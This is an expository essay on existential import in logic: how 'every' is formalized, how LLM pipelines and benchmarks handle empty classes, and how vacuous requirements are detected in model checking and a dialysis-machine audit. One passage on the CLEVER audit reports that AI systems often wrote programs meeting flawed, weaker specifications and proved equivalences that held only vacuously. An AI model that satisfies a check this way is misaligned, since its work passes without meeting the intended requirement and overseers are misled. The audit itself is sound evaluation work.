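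A tool that checks a design normally tests whether the formula holds in every possible run. Like the clause about the operators, this clause is then inside another "every", so it requires an alarm in every run. A factory would fail the check if it had a possible run in which nothing went wrong and no alarm sounded.

### Which versions preserve the square

The modern formulas break most of the relations in the square of opposition, and Chatti and Schang looked for combinations of formulas that restore them. They write each of the four forms in two versions. One version requires the subject class to have a member. The other is neutral, meaning that it can be true without one. For "all", these are the conjoined formula and the plain conditional. The neutral version of "some alarm was acknowledged" is less familiar:

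¬(∃a Alarm(a) ∧ ∀a(Alarm(a) → ¬Ack(a)))

This is equivalent to "if there were any alarms, some were acknowledged". They set aside versions that deny that the class has members, because "some" and "some not" statements would then contradict themselves, and a square of opposition built from such statements is unlikely to have valid relations.

Two versions of four forms make 16 combinations, which Chatti and Schang test with truth tables. Twelve fail because a pair of supposed contradictories can have the same truth value. Contradictories have to differ in existential import, so the choice for "all" settles "some not", and the choice for "no" settles "some". That leaves four combinations, with the following values on night C:

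| Forms with existential import | All | No | Some | Some not | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Some" and "some not" (modern) | true | true | false | false | fails |
| "All" and "some" | false | true | false | true | holds |
| "No" and "some not" | true | false | true | false | holds |
| "All" and "no" | false | false | true | true | holds |

The modern combination fails because the contraries "all" and "no" are both true. Chatti and Schang emphasize that the last combination also works in an empty domain, but all three successful combinations do, because when there are no alarms, the values in the table do not depend on what else is in the domain.

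To preserve the square while keeping the plain conditional for "all", an engineer has to use the third combination, in which "some alarm was acknowledged" is true on a night without alarms. Only the second combination, the older reading that Parsons defends, makes "some" false on night C. It is also the only one of the three that lets us swap the terms in "no S is P" and "some S is P". Chatti and Schang object that the second combination requires "all" to have existential import, which a modern logician may consider arbitrary.

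If all four forms include the clause, the square fails, because "no" and "some" are then both false on night C. Chatti and Schang take this to refute the common view that Aristotle's logic excluded empty terms. But adding a clause to every formula is different from excluding empty classes beforehand, as a sorted logic does. Night C then cannot arise, and all the relations in the square hold.

### Trespassers again

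Textbooks often use a landowner's notice, "All trespassers will be prosecuted," to show that "all" lacks existential import and "some" has it. If nobody trespasses, the notice is true but "Some trespassers will be prosecuted" is false, so the "some" statement does not follow from the notice.

Wong and Hung (2019), in *Trespassers and Existential Import*, object that this argument reads the sentence with "all" as a warning and the one with "some" as a prediction. They imagine a landowner, Joe, who puts up a sign that reads "Some trespassers will be prosecuted", perhaps because he thinks nobody would believe he will pursue every trespasser. If the sign keeps everyone out, as he hopes, his warning is no more false than the usual one with "all". So if the example shows that "all" lacks existential import, it shows the same about "some".

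One could reply that warnings are neither true nor false, but this would not help the textbook argument, which needs the notice with "all" to be true. One could also reply that Joe's sign is a universal statement about a narrower class, such as all trespassers who come at night. Wong and Hung answer that Joe need not have any such class in mind.

They accept that their conclusion may require drastically revising the theory of quantifiers so that "some" expresses only quantity and does not imply existence. The neutral "some" may be enough for Joe's sign. "If there are any trespassers, some of them will be prosecuted" is true when nobody comes and false when people come and Joe prosecutes none of them. It is also easy to write with the ordinary quantifiers. The example undermines the textbook argument, but it does not show that the plain conditional is the wrong formula for the usual notice.

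### Why the shape of a formula is not enough

Corcoran and Masoud criticize the textbook claim on other grounds. Lewis and Langford's *Symbolic Logic* (1932) states that no number of universal premises can validly yield a particular conclusion. This is false as a general rule about modern logic. For instance, ∀x(x = 0 → x = x + x) implies ∃x(x = 0 ∧ x = x + x), because standard logic requires every name, including "0", to stand for something. Likewise, "anything identical to siren 7 was tested" implies that something was tested, namely siren 7.

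Whatever P means, ∀x(S(x) → P(x)) implies ∃x(S(x) ∧ P(x)) exactly when ∃xS(x) is logically true. If ∃xS(x) is logically true, the implication holds because the universal statement and ∃xS(x) together imply the conclusion, and a logical truth can be dropped from the premises. For the other direction, let S(x) mean "x is an alarm" and P(x) mean "x was acknowledged", and suppose that "every alarm was acknowledged" implies "some alarm was acknowledged". If every alarm was acknowledged, then some alarm was, so there was an alarm. If not, the staff missed an alarm, so again there was one. There is therefore an alarm in every possible case, which means that ∃xS(x) is logically true.

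It is not logically true, since some nights are quiet. Defenders of the textbooks can therefore reply that the textbook rule holds for the formulas textbooks mostly discuss. Corcoran and Masoud agree that no formula of the form ∀x(Ax → Bx) has existential import when A and B are simple predicate letters. The exceptions have a more complex "if" part whose structure guarantees that something satisfies it.

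But such exceptions are easy to construct. In this terminology, a predicate carries import if it is logically true that something satisfies it. *Existential-Import Mathematics* (Masoud and Corcoran 2015) states that every non-empty set a formula can define has both a defining predicate that carries import and one that does not. For example, the even numbers are the numbers that equal y + y for some y, and also the numbers that do not equal y + (y + 1) for any y. The first description carries import, because adding any number to itself gives a result. The second does not, because logic alone does not fix what "+" and "1" mean.

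The same can be done with alarms. Replace Alarm(a) with

∃b Alarm(b) → Alarm(a)

or "if there are any alarms, a is one". On nights A and B this is true of exactly the alarms. Something always satisfies it: an alarm if there is one, and otherwise everything in the log. For a predicate without import that also picks out the alarms on those nights, the engineer can write "a is an alarm, and something else in the log is not", since logic does not guarantee that the log contains anything besides alarms.

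With the import-carrying predicate, the requirement becomes

∀a((∃b Alarm(b) → Alarm(a)) → Ack(a))

This formula has existential import by Corcoran and Masoud's definition, but it does not imply that there was an alarm. On night C, it means that the staff acknowledged everything in the log, including door openings and temperature readings.

An even simpler rewriting, ∀a(a = a → (Alarm(a) → Ack(a))), is equivalent to the plain conditional. Its "if" part is true of everything, so it too has existential import by the definition. But it implies only that something in the log was acknowledged if it was an alarm, and a door opening satisfies that because it is not an alarm. Corcoran and Masoud themselves say there is "less to this than meets the eye".

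An engineer can therefore tell whether a formula contains the supervisor's assumption by checking whether it implies ∃a Alarm(a). The conjoined formula does, but the plain conditional does not. No program can decide this for every first-order formula, but evaluating a formula on night C, which had no alarms, settles some cases. If the formula is true on that night, it does not imply that there were alarms. If it is false, the test is inconclusive, because the formula may be false for another reason, such as a door opening that nobody acknowledged.

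## How language models translate universal sentences

An engineer who writes the formula himself can choose among these encodings. If he gives the sentence to a language model instead, the model and the software around it determine the encoding, and he may never notice that there were alternatives.

### From the sentence to the prover

Some systems combine a language model with a prover, a program that searches for formal proofs. Such a system typically handles the alarm sentence in four steps:

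1. The system receives the sentence "Every alarm raised overnight was acknowledged within 60 seconds", along with any others that belong to the same argument.
2. The model chooses predicates, such as Alarm(x) for "x is an alarm raised overnight" and Ack(x) for "the staff acknowledged x within 60 seconds".
3. The model matches "every" to the conditional template and fills in the predicates, which gives ∀x(Alarm(x) → Ack(x)).
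4. A program rewrites the formula in the prover's own syntax, and the prover checks whether a given conclusion follows.

The assumption that there were alarms is lost at step 3. The sentence still carries it at step 1, and the predicates chosen at step 2 leave open whether anything satisfies them. But the template has slots only for the subject class and the property attributed to it, not for the claim that the class has members. The prover at step 4 has only the formula, so if the day supervisor asks whether some alarm was acknowledged, it will find no proof.

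### A system that puts the assumption back

SemEval is a yearly competition in which research teams test language software on shared tasks. Task 11 of 2026 asked for programs that judge whether syllogisms are valid, regardless of how plausible they sound. The organizers followed Aristotelian logic, in which "all A are B" implies "some A is B".

*UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues, 2026) describes Charles University's entry, which works much like the pipeline above. Qwen3 4B Thinking, a small model with four billion parameters, translates each sentence into a formula in LaTeX, the usual notation for typesetting mathematics. Fixed rules then convert the LaTeX into the syntax of Prover9, a prover for first-order logic. When the team instead had the model write Prover9 syntax directly, 18% of the formulas contained syntax errors, and accuracy on the team's validation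 examples fell from 95.8% to 86.0%.

The prompt specifies a formula "consisting of two atomic formulas" if possible, which for the alarm sentence would be Alarm(x) and Ack(x). Adding a non-emptiness clause brings the count to three, because Alarm then occurs twice. A model that follows the prompt closely will therefore leave the clause out.

Prover9 does not assume existential import either, so without a correction the system would have rejected the nine traditional forms that depend on it. Kartáč and colleagues generate the missing "some" statements with a rule-based program that extracts the predicates from the existing formulas. For the alarm sentence, that statement is ∃x(Alarm(x) ∧ Ack(x)). Together with the plain conditional, it is equivalent to the formula with the non-emptiness clause.

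Such a rule can fail to supply the assumption a syllogism needs. The form called Camenos runs "all P are M; no M are S; therefore some S are not P". The "some" statements that correspond to its premises are "some P are M" and "some M are not S". Neither implies that there are any S, so the conclusion still does not follow. The program also has to convert "no M are S" to "no S are M" and add "some S are not M". The rule suits textbook syllogisms better than factory requirements. Applied to "Every person who enters the robot cage triggers an emergency stop", it would add that somebody enters the cage.

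On the official leaderboard, the system judged 95.29% of the test syllogisms correctly. It came 19th of 35, because the ranking also penalized differences in accuracy between plausible and implausible arguments.

The team found few bad translations among its errors. It attributes ten of the 21 errors on 500 validation examples to wrong labels in the data, nine to ambiguity between kinds of logic and two to incorrect formulas. It attributes six of the ten errors on the test set to ambiguity and four to incorrect formulas.

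One ambiguous case has the premises "no birds are fish" and "every bird is an animal" and the conclusion "some animals are birds." The data set labels it invalid because a proper syllogism may not mention birds in all three sentences, but the system accepted it. The conclusion follows only with the added statement that some bird is an animal.

Five of the nine ambiguous validation errors involved premises that begin "It is not true that any", such as "It is not true that any flower is a plant". The system translated this as "not every flower is a plant", but in the data set it means "no flower is a plant". The next premise is that all roses are flowers, and the conclusion is that some roses are not plants. The conclusion follows under the data set's reading, by one of the nine forms that need existential import, but not under the system's.

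The same ambiguity would matter in the control room. On night B, the staff acknowledged two of the three alarms, so "It is not true that any alarm was acknowledged" is true if it means "not every alarm" and false if it means "no alarm". On night C, under the modern formulas, the sentence is false on the first reading and true on the second.

### Which logic do models follow?

Other benchmarks use the modern convention. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2026) defines "all S are P" as S ⊆ P (every member of S is a member of P), which is true when S is empty. A model that accepts Barbari as valid is right by SemEval's definition and wrong by this one. Scores on syllogisms therefore depend partly on whether the model and the benchmark use the same convention.

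In *A Syllogistic Probe* (January 2026), Zang, Ding and colleagues use this difference to find out which convention models follow. They assembled 200 sets of three terms. In half of them the subject of the conclusion has members, and in the other half it is an empty class, like unicorns. One language model proposed each subject term, and the researchers kept it only if several other models all agreed on whether it was empty. They put each set into all 24 traditionally valid forms, in Chinese and in English, and asked the models being tested to judge whether each of the resulting 9,600 syllogisms was valid.

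Every answer counts towards two scores. Traditional accuracy is the share of syllogisms that the model accepts, since traditional logic accepts all 24 forms. For modern accuracy, the model must accept the 15 unconditionally valid forms and reject the other nine.

A model that always answers "valid" scores 100% on traditional accuracy and 15/24, or 62.5%, on modern accuracy. A model that follows modern logic perfectly scores 62.5% on traditional accuracy and 100% on modern accuracy. Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model in the study, answered "valid" to every English syllogism in the main results. It also earned a perfect consistency score, which measures how many of the 24 forms get the same answer every time. A modern accuracy in the sixties is therefore no evidence that a model follows modern logic. How often the model accepts the nine disputed forms is more informative.

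The table gives the English results. In each cell, the first figure is for subject terms with members and the second for empty ones. The last column is calculated from the rejection rates that Zang and colleagues report.

| Model | Traditional accuracy (%) | Modern accuracy (%) | Disputed forms accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.3 / 94.0 | 68.8 / 67.8 | 82.9 / 85.0 |
| GPT-5 | 62.5 / 62.5 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 |
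| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 70.0 / 84.1 | 92.5 / 78.4 | 20.0 / 57.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 63.5 / 98.4 | 99.0 / 64.0 | 2.7 / 95.8 |
| Qwen3-8B without thinking | 85.5 / 86.7 | 69.6 / 64.6 | 71.2 / 79.4 |
| Qwen3-8B with thinking | 64.8 / 65.3 | 97.7 / 97.2 | 6.2 / 7.4 |

GPT-4o mostly followed traditional logic, while GPT-5 always followed modern logic. The "thinking" version of Qwen3-8B, which writes out its reasoning before answering, was far closer to modern logic than the ordinary version.

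The results for Claude and Gemini are stranger. Both accepted the disputed forms much more often when the class was empty, which is the opposite of what one would expect. Gemini went from almost never accepting them to almost always, and in Chinese its acceptance rate rose from 29% to 97%.

Zang and colleagues suggest that counterexamples are harder to construct when there are no concrete instances to think about. But an empty class already provides the counterexample, as night C does for the alarms. Perhaps a model treats an argument about unicorns as part of a story in which unicorns exist, much as people accept sentences about Colombian princes. Zang and colleagues test neither explanation.

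The wording of the prompt also matters. Zang and colleagues used an ordinary prompt and a "prior-check" prompt, which first asks the model whether the three terms are empty sets and tells it to keep that in mind. The main results for the openly available models, including both versions of Qwen3-8B, match the appendix figures for the prior-check prompt. Zang and colleagues do not state which prompt they gave the GPT, Claude and Gemini models, although they report those results alongside the others.

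With the ordinary prompt, Qwen3-8B with thinking accepted the disputed forms about a third of the time, instead of 6 or 7%. The much larger Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct accepted them 29% of the time for classes with members and 43% for empty ones, but less than 1% of the time with the prior-check prompt. Raising the question of emptiness evidently pushes these models towards modern logic, but an engineer who just pastes in a requirement doesn't raise it.

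The prior-check prompt also makes some of the scores hard to interpret. Five of the nine disputed forms, including Barbari, become valid if we add the premise that the conclusion's subject term has members. If a model has answered that the term has members and been told to keep that in mind, it could reasonably use this as a premise and accept those five forms, but the modern score would count that as a mistake. This doesn't justify accepting them when the class is empty.

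Zang and colleagues conclude from these results that models shift towards modern logic as they grow, and that training them to think speeds up the shift. The comparison of the two versions of Qwen3-8B supports the second claim. The evidence on size is more mixed. Among the Qwen3 models with thinking, modern accuracy for English classes with members fell from 97.7% at 8 billion parameters to 87.5% at 14 billion and 84.5% at 32 billion. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, accepted about 98% of the disputed English syllogisms.

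A model could also get a high modern score without considering whether any class is empty. Only the nine disputed forms have two universal premises and a "some" conclusion, so a model that rejected every syllogism with that pattern and accepted the rest would score 100%. Syllogisms that are invalid on both readings would have helped to show whether the models were checking validity at all, but the data set contains none.

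### From "all" to "there was at least one"

Spychalska's experiments with mermogliny showed that asking whether "some" follows from "all" tests only indirectly whether someone assumes existence. *There is No Spoon*, by Wörgötter, Lai and Schuster, presented at the 2026 language resources conference LREC, tests models more directly. It pairs sentences such as "All unicorns hit the ball" with "There was at least one unicorn". Models had to say whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. If "all" is translated with the standard formula, the answer is "neither".

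The 16,000 sentence pairs covered ten determiners, including "every", "all", "some" and "no", and both real and fictional nouns. The first sentence was a plain statement, a question, an "if" clause or a statement with "might". The second sentence was "There was no unicorn" in half the pairs.

For plain statements paired with "There was at least one", the models usually labelled the second sentence as entailed by the first. The rate was 91.7% for Gemma 3 12B, 88.6% for Llama 3.1 8B and 86.6% for DeBERTa, an older model trained for this kind of labelling. These averages include sentences with "no", which the models mostly labelled "contradiction".

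When the first sentence was a question, such as "Did every unicorn hit the ball?", the rate fell to 72.2% for DeBERTa and 58.8% for Llama, but rose to 94.6% for Gemma. This broadly resembles how English speakers respond to questions, since they tend to keep the assumption too.

A preliminary test casts doubt on some of these figures. Llama and Gemma tended to label any negated second sentence a contradiction, whatever the first sentence was, so Wörgötter and colleagues disregarded the negative pairs for both models in this setting. Gemma's high rate in all four settings may also reflect a general preference for answering "entailment". The models behaved more consistently after further training on general inference data, which the researchers say contained no examples of this kind of presupposition. The study did not test people for comparison.

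After the further training, Llama inferred existence less often for fictional nouns (68.5% of the time) than for real ones (82.1%). When the text first stated that there is a world where unicorns are fictional, Llama gave "entailment" an average probability of only 0.10 to 0.23, depending on the setting.

So these models were less likely to infer existence when a class was fictional, while Claude and Gemini in *A Syllogistic Probe* were more likely to accept a "some" conclusion when the class was empty. The two studies used different models, but also different questions. "There was at least one unicorn" asserts existence, while "Some unicorns are hairy" may only express quantity, like Joe's sign warning that some trespassers will be prosecuted. A model that interprets "some" this way can accept the conclusion without assuming that unicorns exist.

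### Judging an inference and writing a formula

Neither study shows what formula a model would write. A model might answer that "every alarm was acknowledged" entails that there was an alarm, and still translate the sentence as ∀x(Alarm(x) → Ack(x)), because logic textbooks translate "every" that way. Conversely, a model that rejects Barbari might add a non-emptiness clause if the prompt stated that the sentence comes from a report. These possibilities are inferences rather than experimental results, since *A Syllogistic Probe* recorded only verdicts and the LREC study only labels.

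The SemEval system provides some indirect support. It classified 95.8% of the validation examples correctly when its 4B model wrote the formulas and Prover9 judged them. The same model was 84.2% accurate when it judged the English syllogisms itself and 79.2% accurate when it judged the formulas. A model's skill in writing formulas can therefore differ considerably from its skill in judging inferences. But these figures combine all the forms, so they do not show whether the model handled existence differently in the two tasks.

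A direct measurement would give models universal sentences in context, some as standing rules and some as reports, and count how often their formulas imply that the subject class has members. *A Syllogistic Probe*, the LREC study and the SemEval paper do not include such a count or test any model released in the second half of 2026. The difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5 suggests that results for older models may not carry over to newer ones, and Gemini's results suggest that newer models do not always move closer to the modern logical reading.

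Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, score the formulas that models write by comparing them with reference formulas. The 541 tasks involve writing formal assertions about Java classes such as lists. Their tool, Monty, has a language model translate each candidate formula back into English and compare it with the original sentence, clause by clause. It also runs the code on generated test inputs. With Qwen2.5-Coder, this raised the share of returned formulas that were correct from 75% to 91.6% on one data set.

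One of their examples concerns inserting an element into a list "if the index is valid". A candidate formula required the index to be less than the size of the list, which excludes insertion at the end, where the index equals the size. No index meets that condition on an empty list, so a requirement that applies only under that condition would be vacuously true. Comparing the clauses revealed the mistake because the English version contained the wrong limit.

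Translating the formula back into English and comparing it with the original sentence would probably not reveal a lost existence assumption. The plain conditional translates back to "every alarm was acknowledged", which is the sentence the engineer started with, and the reader will again assume that there were alarms.

### Flaws in the reference formulas

Comparing a model's formula with a reference works only if the reference is right. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) audits the references in CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 programming problems for the proof assistant Lean. For each problem, a model reads an English description of a function, writes a formal specification and proves it equivalent to the reference specification, which a person wrote. The model must also write a program and prove that the program meets the reference specification.

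The auditors ran three systems, based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, that could report a task as impossible because of a benchmark error. The auditors concluded that 80 of the 161 reference specifications were flawed. The CLEVER team reviewed and accepted all of these findings.

Four of the flawed specifications lacked a clause for an edge case. Edge cases include empty lists, zero, single-element lists and other special inputs, so the missing clauses were not necessarily non-emptiness clauses.

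A more frequent mistake, found in 15 specifications, was to write "P and Q" where the author meant "if P, then Q". For the alarm requirement, this would give

∀a(Alarm(a) ∧ Ack(a))

or "everything in the log is an alarm and was acknowledged". The formula is false on any night when someone opens a door. Yet it does imply that there was an alarm, because the domain cannot be empty. An engineer who checks only whether the existence assumption has survived would accept it.

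Trying to prove programs correct exposed only about half of the flawed references. In the other cases, the systems often wrote a program that met the flawed specification. Claude did so for 13 of the 17 specifications that omitted a requirement or contained a trivially true part, but for only 21 of the other 64 entries with a flawed specification or helper definition. Sosso and colleagues call this comparison exploratory, but the difference makes sense because a weaker specification is easier to meet.

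To show that two specifications are equivalent, CLEVER requires a proof that every program meets one exactly when it meets the other. This condition holds vacuously if no program can meet either specification, and Claude proved two such equivalences.

Sometimes the model's specification differed from the reference, but both were defensible. Of the 142 causes the auditors assigned to these mismatches across Claude's runs, 73 concerned the limits of the allowed inputs, such as what a function should do with zero or an empty list. The English descriptions often left such cases open, just as the alarm requirement does not mention nights without alarms.

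More detailed instructions, which covered edge cases among other things, reduced the number of Claude's specifications with clear errors from 10 to 2. But the number that Claude could prove equivalent to the reference also fell slightly, from 59 to 56, because Claude still had to guess which reading each reference used.

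## Detecting requirements that hold only because nothing triggers them

An engineer may not know whether the author of a requirement assumed that its subject class has members, but can often find out whether it does. For a requirement of the form "whenever p, then q", this means checking whether the trigger p ever occurs. If p never occurs, a checking tool will still report success, which engineers call a vacuous pass.

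### Three causes of an empty class

The control room can be without overnight alarms for three different reasons:

- Background facts rule them out. Suppose an alarm goes off when an oven passes 400 °C, but the scale of its temperature sensor ends at 300 °C. No reading can ever set off the alarm.
- Other requirements rule them out. Suppose an energy-saving rule keeps the alarm unit off between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. The factory can obey this rule and the alarm requirement together, but only by never having an overnight alarm. Every night is then like night D, when someone had switched off the unit.
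- They did not occur in this system or this run. Perhaps the designer forgot to connect the sensors to the alarm unit, so that no run of the system contains an alarm. Or the design is fine and the night was quiet, like night C.

The formula ∀a(Alarm(a) → Ack(a)) is true in all these cases. An engineer can find the fault with the oven from just the requirement and a description of the sensor. He needs the other requirements to find the clash with the energy-saving rule, and a model of the system to find the missing connection. Only the log shows that a particular night was quiet, and a count of alarms is enough to establish this. The count is zero on both night C and night D, so he also has to know whether the unit was on.

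### Checking the same design twice

A model checker is a program that tests whether a temporal formula holds in every possible run of a modelled system. If the formula fails, the program returns a counterexample, a run that breaks it. If the formula holds, the engineer usually learns nothing more. According to *Vacuous Real-time Requirements* (Post, Hoenicke and Podelski, 2011), Beatty and Bryant were the first to notice that a formula can pass merely because its "if" part never comes true in the model. They called this antecedent failure.

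To look for requirements that hold only because nothing triggers them, vacuity detection changes the formula and reruns the check. In the earlier requirement G(p → q), p is "an alarm goes off" and q is "an acknowledgement arrives within the next 60 seconds".

1. The engineer runs the model checker on G(p → q), and the formula passes.
2. He replaces q with "false". The result, G(p → false), is equivalent to G¬p, "no alarm ever goes off".
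3. He runs the model checker on the new formula. If it passes too, no run of the system contains an alarm, and the first result was a vacuous pass.
4. If the new formula fails, the model checker returns a run in which an alarm goes off. The original formula holds in every run, so in this one an acknowledgement arrives in time.

The run in step 4 is called a witness. It is a counterexample to the changed formula and an example of the original requirement being triggered and met. The engineer can read it to check whether the alarm and the acknowledgement look the way he expected.

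The replacement has to make the formula harder to satisfy. Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues give a common rule in *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity*. A part under an even number of negations becomes "false", and a part under an odd number becomes "true". Since p → q is equivalent to ¬p ∨ q, q becomes "false" and p becomes "true".

Replacing p gives G q, which means that at every moment an acknowledgement arrives within the next 60 seconds, whether or not there is an alarm. If this formula passes, the acknowledge button may be stuck, and vacuity detection would flag the original requirement even if the system raises plenty of alarms. Vacuity in the model-checking sense therefore covers any part of a formula that makes no difference to the result, not only an empty subject class.

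The rule needs refining when the same part occurs more than once. Fisman and colleagues give the example G(busy → F grant) ∧ G(¬busy → F grant), which means that a grant eventually follows whenever the system is busy and whenever it is not. "Busy" occurs once with a negation and once without, so a value that makes one half harder to satisfy can make the other half easier. One definition therefore replaces "busy" in both places with a new variable x and requires the formula to hold however x varies over time. The example passes this test because, whatever x is, the formula means only that there will always be another grant.

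Ilan Beer, Shoham Ben-David, Cindy Eisner and Yoav Rodeh developed much of this method at IBM and published a full account in 2001 as *Efficient Detection of Vacuity in Temporal Model Checking*. Later writers usually cite their report that about 20% of formulas passed vacuously in the first verification runs on a new hardware design, and that such passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the formula or the model of the design's environment. This reflects one company's experience with hardware, and one would expect the most mistakes in first runs. We cannot infer from it how many vacuous requirements remain in a specification that people have already reviewed, or how many there would be in one that a language model wrote.

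A vacuity check is also weaker than the clause F p, since it requires an alarm in at least one run rather than in every run. For most designs this is closer to what the engineer wants to know, which is whether the system can raise an alarm at all. But a design that passes can still have a night C, and the check doesn't help the supervisor who signs the form for that night.

### Requirements that disable each other

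Vacuity detection in a model checker needs a model of the system, and engineers often write requirements before there is anything to model. Post and colleagues look for vacuity in the requirements alone. Their example comes from two rules about a button:

1. If someone presses the button for more than 5 seconds, an assist function never stays off for more than 10 seconds afterwards.
2. Nobody ever presses the button for more than 3 seconds.

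A system can satisfy both rules, so an ordinary consistency check finds nothing wrong. But any such system satisfies the first rule vacuously, because nobody presses the button long enough to trigger it. Post and colleagues suggest deleting the second rule or limiting it to the time before start-up.

Post and colleagues call a requirement vacuous in a set if some simpler requirement is equivalent to it once all the others hold. In the example, the second rule makes the first equivalent to "nobody ever presses the button for more than 5 seconds", so the part about the assist function has no effect. They assume that an engineer who writes something down wants to see its effect in the system, so a part with no effect probably indicates an error.

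Their algorithm turns each requirement into an automaton, a diagram of states and transitions with clocks. The states record how much of a forbidden sequence has happened. For the first requirement, the sequence is a long press followed by more than 10 seconds without the assist function. The algorithm runs all the automata side by side and tests whether each requirement can reach the last stage before a violation. The first requirement can't, because its automaton moves to the next stage only after the button has been held for 5 seconds, and the second automaton allows the button to stay down for at most 3.

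Post and colleagues tried this on more than 200 requirements for ten components from automotive projects at Bosch. Eight components had no vacuous requirements, one had some, and one was too complex for their program. They think vacuous requirements are common while people are still collecting requirements, and that manual reviews remove most of them. The results fit this explanation, but the study did not count the vacuous requirements before the reviews.

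Fisman and colleagues generalize the idea as inherent vacuity, which they define in two ways. Under the first definition, a specification is inherently vacuous if replacing some part of it with a variable that can take any value leaves its meaning unchanged. Under the second, every system that satisfies the specification must do so vacuously. The second definition looks easier to meet, because the part that makes no difference could vary from system to system.

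The two are equivalent. Suppose every system that satisfies a specification does so vacuously, but each part of the specification matters in at least one of those systems. We can take one such system for each part and combine them into a single system with several possible starting points. The combined system satisfies the specification, so some part must be idle in it. That part is then idle in each of the original systems, including the one in which it matters, which is a contradiction.

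The alarm requirement on its own is not inherently vacuous, because a system can raise alarms and have them acknowledged. If the energy-saving rule means that there are no overnight alarms, the two together are

G(p → q) ∧ G¬p

This is equivalent to G¬p. Since q could be anything without changing the meaning, the pair is inherently vacuous.

Fisman and colleagues show that a program can test for inherent vacuity using memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the formula. The same bound applies to testing whether any system run satisfies the formula, which is one of the most basic checks on a specification. For systems that have to react to outside inputs, the vacuity test takes much more computation, but it is still no harder than the corresponding basic check.

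### Four queries about a dialysis machine

In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, Hall and Eiers (2026) combine this kind of analysis with autoformalization. Their system, VERIMED, uses a language model to translate a whole set of requirements into formulas that share one list of variables. It then tests the formulas with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a formula about numbers and true-or-false values can be true and, if so, returns values that make it true.

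They write C for the background facts, such as that flow rates are never negative. Each conditional requirement has the form ρᵢ = (pᵢ → qᵢ), and the full model M is the conjunction of C and all the requirements. M∖ᵢ stands for M without requirement i. VERIMED puts four queries to the solver:

| Query | Formula for a conditional requirement | Meaning if nothing satisfies it |
|---|---|---|
| Global consistency | M | The requirements contradict each other |
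| Vacuousness | C ∧ pᵢ | Background facts rule out the trigger |
| Violatability | C ∧ pᵢ ∧ ¬qᵢ | Background facts alone prevent any violation |
| Redundancy | M∖ᵢ ∧ pᵢ ∧ ¬qᵢ | The other requirements prevent any violation |

Some requirements are unconditional, such as a rule that a value must always stay within a range. They have no trigger, so VERIMED leaves them out of the vacuousness query and uses ¬ρᵢ in place of pᵢ ∧ ¬qᵢ in the last two queries.

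Hall and Eiers applied the queries to 64 safety requirements for a hemodialysis machine, which cleans a patient's blood outside the body. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the formulas, and the solver accepted the first version. The requirements were consistent, and the background facts alone did not guarantee any of them. All 39 conditional requirements passed the vacuousness query. Two of the 64 were redundant.

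The 39 passes are weaker evidence than they may seem, because the query tests each trigger only against the background facts. A trigger fails only if it contradicts itself or those facts. The oven alarm would fail if the facts included the end of the sensor's scale. The overnight alarms would pass, because the query doesn't take the energy-saving rule into account.

Requirement 11 for the dialysis machine is a real example of a requirement that holds only because nothing triggers it. If the venous pressure falls below its lower limit during initiation, the software must stop the blood pump and raise an alarm. Under Requirement 55, however, the venous pressure is always at least 22.5 mmHg above that limit, so the condition in Requirement 11 is never met.

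1. The trigger of requirement 11 includes v < l.
2. The background facts allow this, so requirement 11 passes the vacuousness query.
3. Requirement 55 adds v ≥ l + 22.5.
4. No numbers satisfy both v < l and v ≥ l + 22.5. With requirement 55 in force, the trigger can't occur.
5. The redundancy query looks for a case in which the trigger occurs, the software fails to respond and all the other requirements hold. There is none, so VERIMED flags requirement 11 as redundant and names requirement 55 among the causes.

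An engineer who took "redundant" to mean "superfluous" might delete requirement 11, which would be a serious mistake. The query assumes that the machine obeys all the other requirements, but if the pressure does fall below the limit, the machine is violating requirement 55, and requirement 11 stops the pump. Whoever wrote requirement 55 may only have meant to specify where the machine should set the limit. Hall and Eiers treat redundancy as a reason for an engineer to look again. The engineer has to decide whether the other requirement is meant to rule out the trigger or whether one of the two is too strong.

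The second redundant requirement follows the same pattern. Under requirement 56, the machine must separate the dialyzer from the flow of dialysis fluid when the fluid's conductivity leaves its permitted range. Requirement 42 is that the conductivity stay between 12.5 and 16.0 mS/cm. Safety specifications often contain such pairs, with one rule setting a limit and another specifying what to do if the machine exceeds it. If the formulas treat both rules as true, the limit is never exceeded, so the second rule looks redundant.

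The redundancy query also flags requirements whose triggers can occur, for instance an exact duplicate of another requirement. And it can miss a trigger that the rest of the set has disabled. Consider these two rules:

- Every alarm raised overnight sounds the siren.
- The siren never sounds overnight.

Together the two rules imply that there are no overnight alarms, but all four queries return clean results. The rules are consistent, because a night without alarms satisfies both. The background facts allow overnight alarms and violations of either rule. Neither rule is redundant, since a silent overnight alarm breaks only the first, and a siren on a night without alarms breaks only the second.

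The definition by Post and colleagues covers this case. For a conditional p → q, the simpler requirement is ¬p. The two are equivalent in the context of the other requirements exactly when

M∖ᵢ ∧ pᵢ ∧ qᵢ

has no solution. This means that the trigger can't occur while the system obeys every requirement, including the one under test. The formula has no solution for the rule about alarms and the siren, and none for requirement 11. It does have one for an ordinary duplicate, which this query would therefore leave alone. An engineer using a system like VERIMED could add it as a fifth query at little cost.

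VERIMED also describes only the current state of the machine. Hall and Eiers note that it has to approximate requirements such as "the blood pump stops and remains stopped". It can test whether a trigger is possible in some state, but not whether the machine could ever reach that state. Testing reachability requires a model of how the machine moves from one state to the next, as in model checking.

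### Theorems with impossible hypotheses

Theorems in the proof assistant Lean can be vacuous too. A theorem states that its conclusion holds for everything that satisfies its hypotheses. If the hypotheses contradict each other, nothing satisfies them, and Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion, because anything follows from a contradiction.

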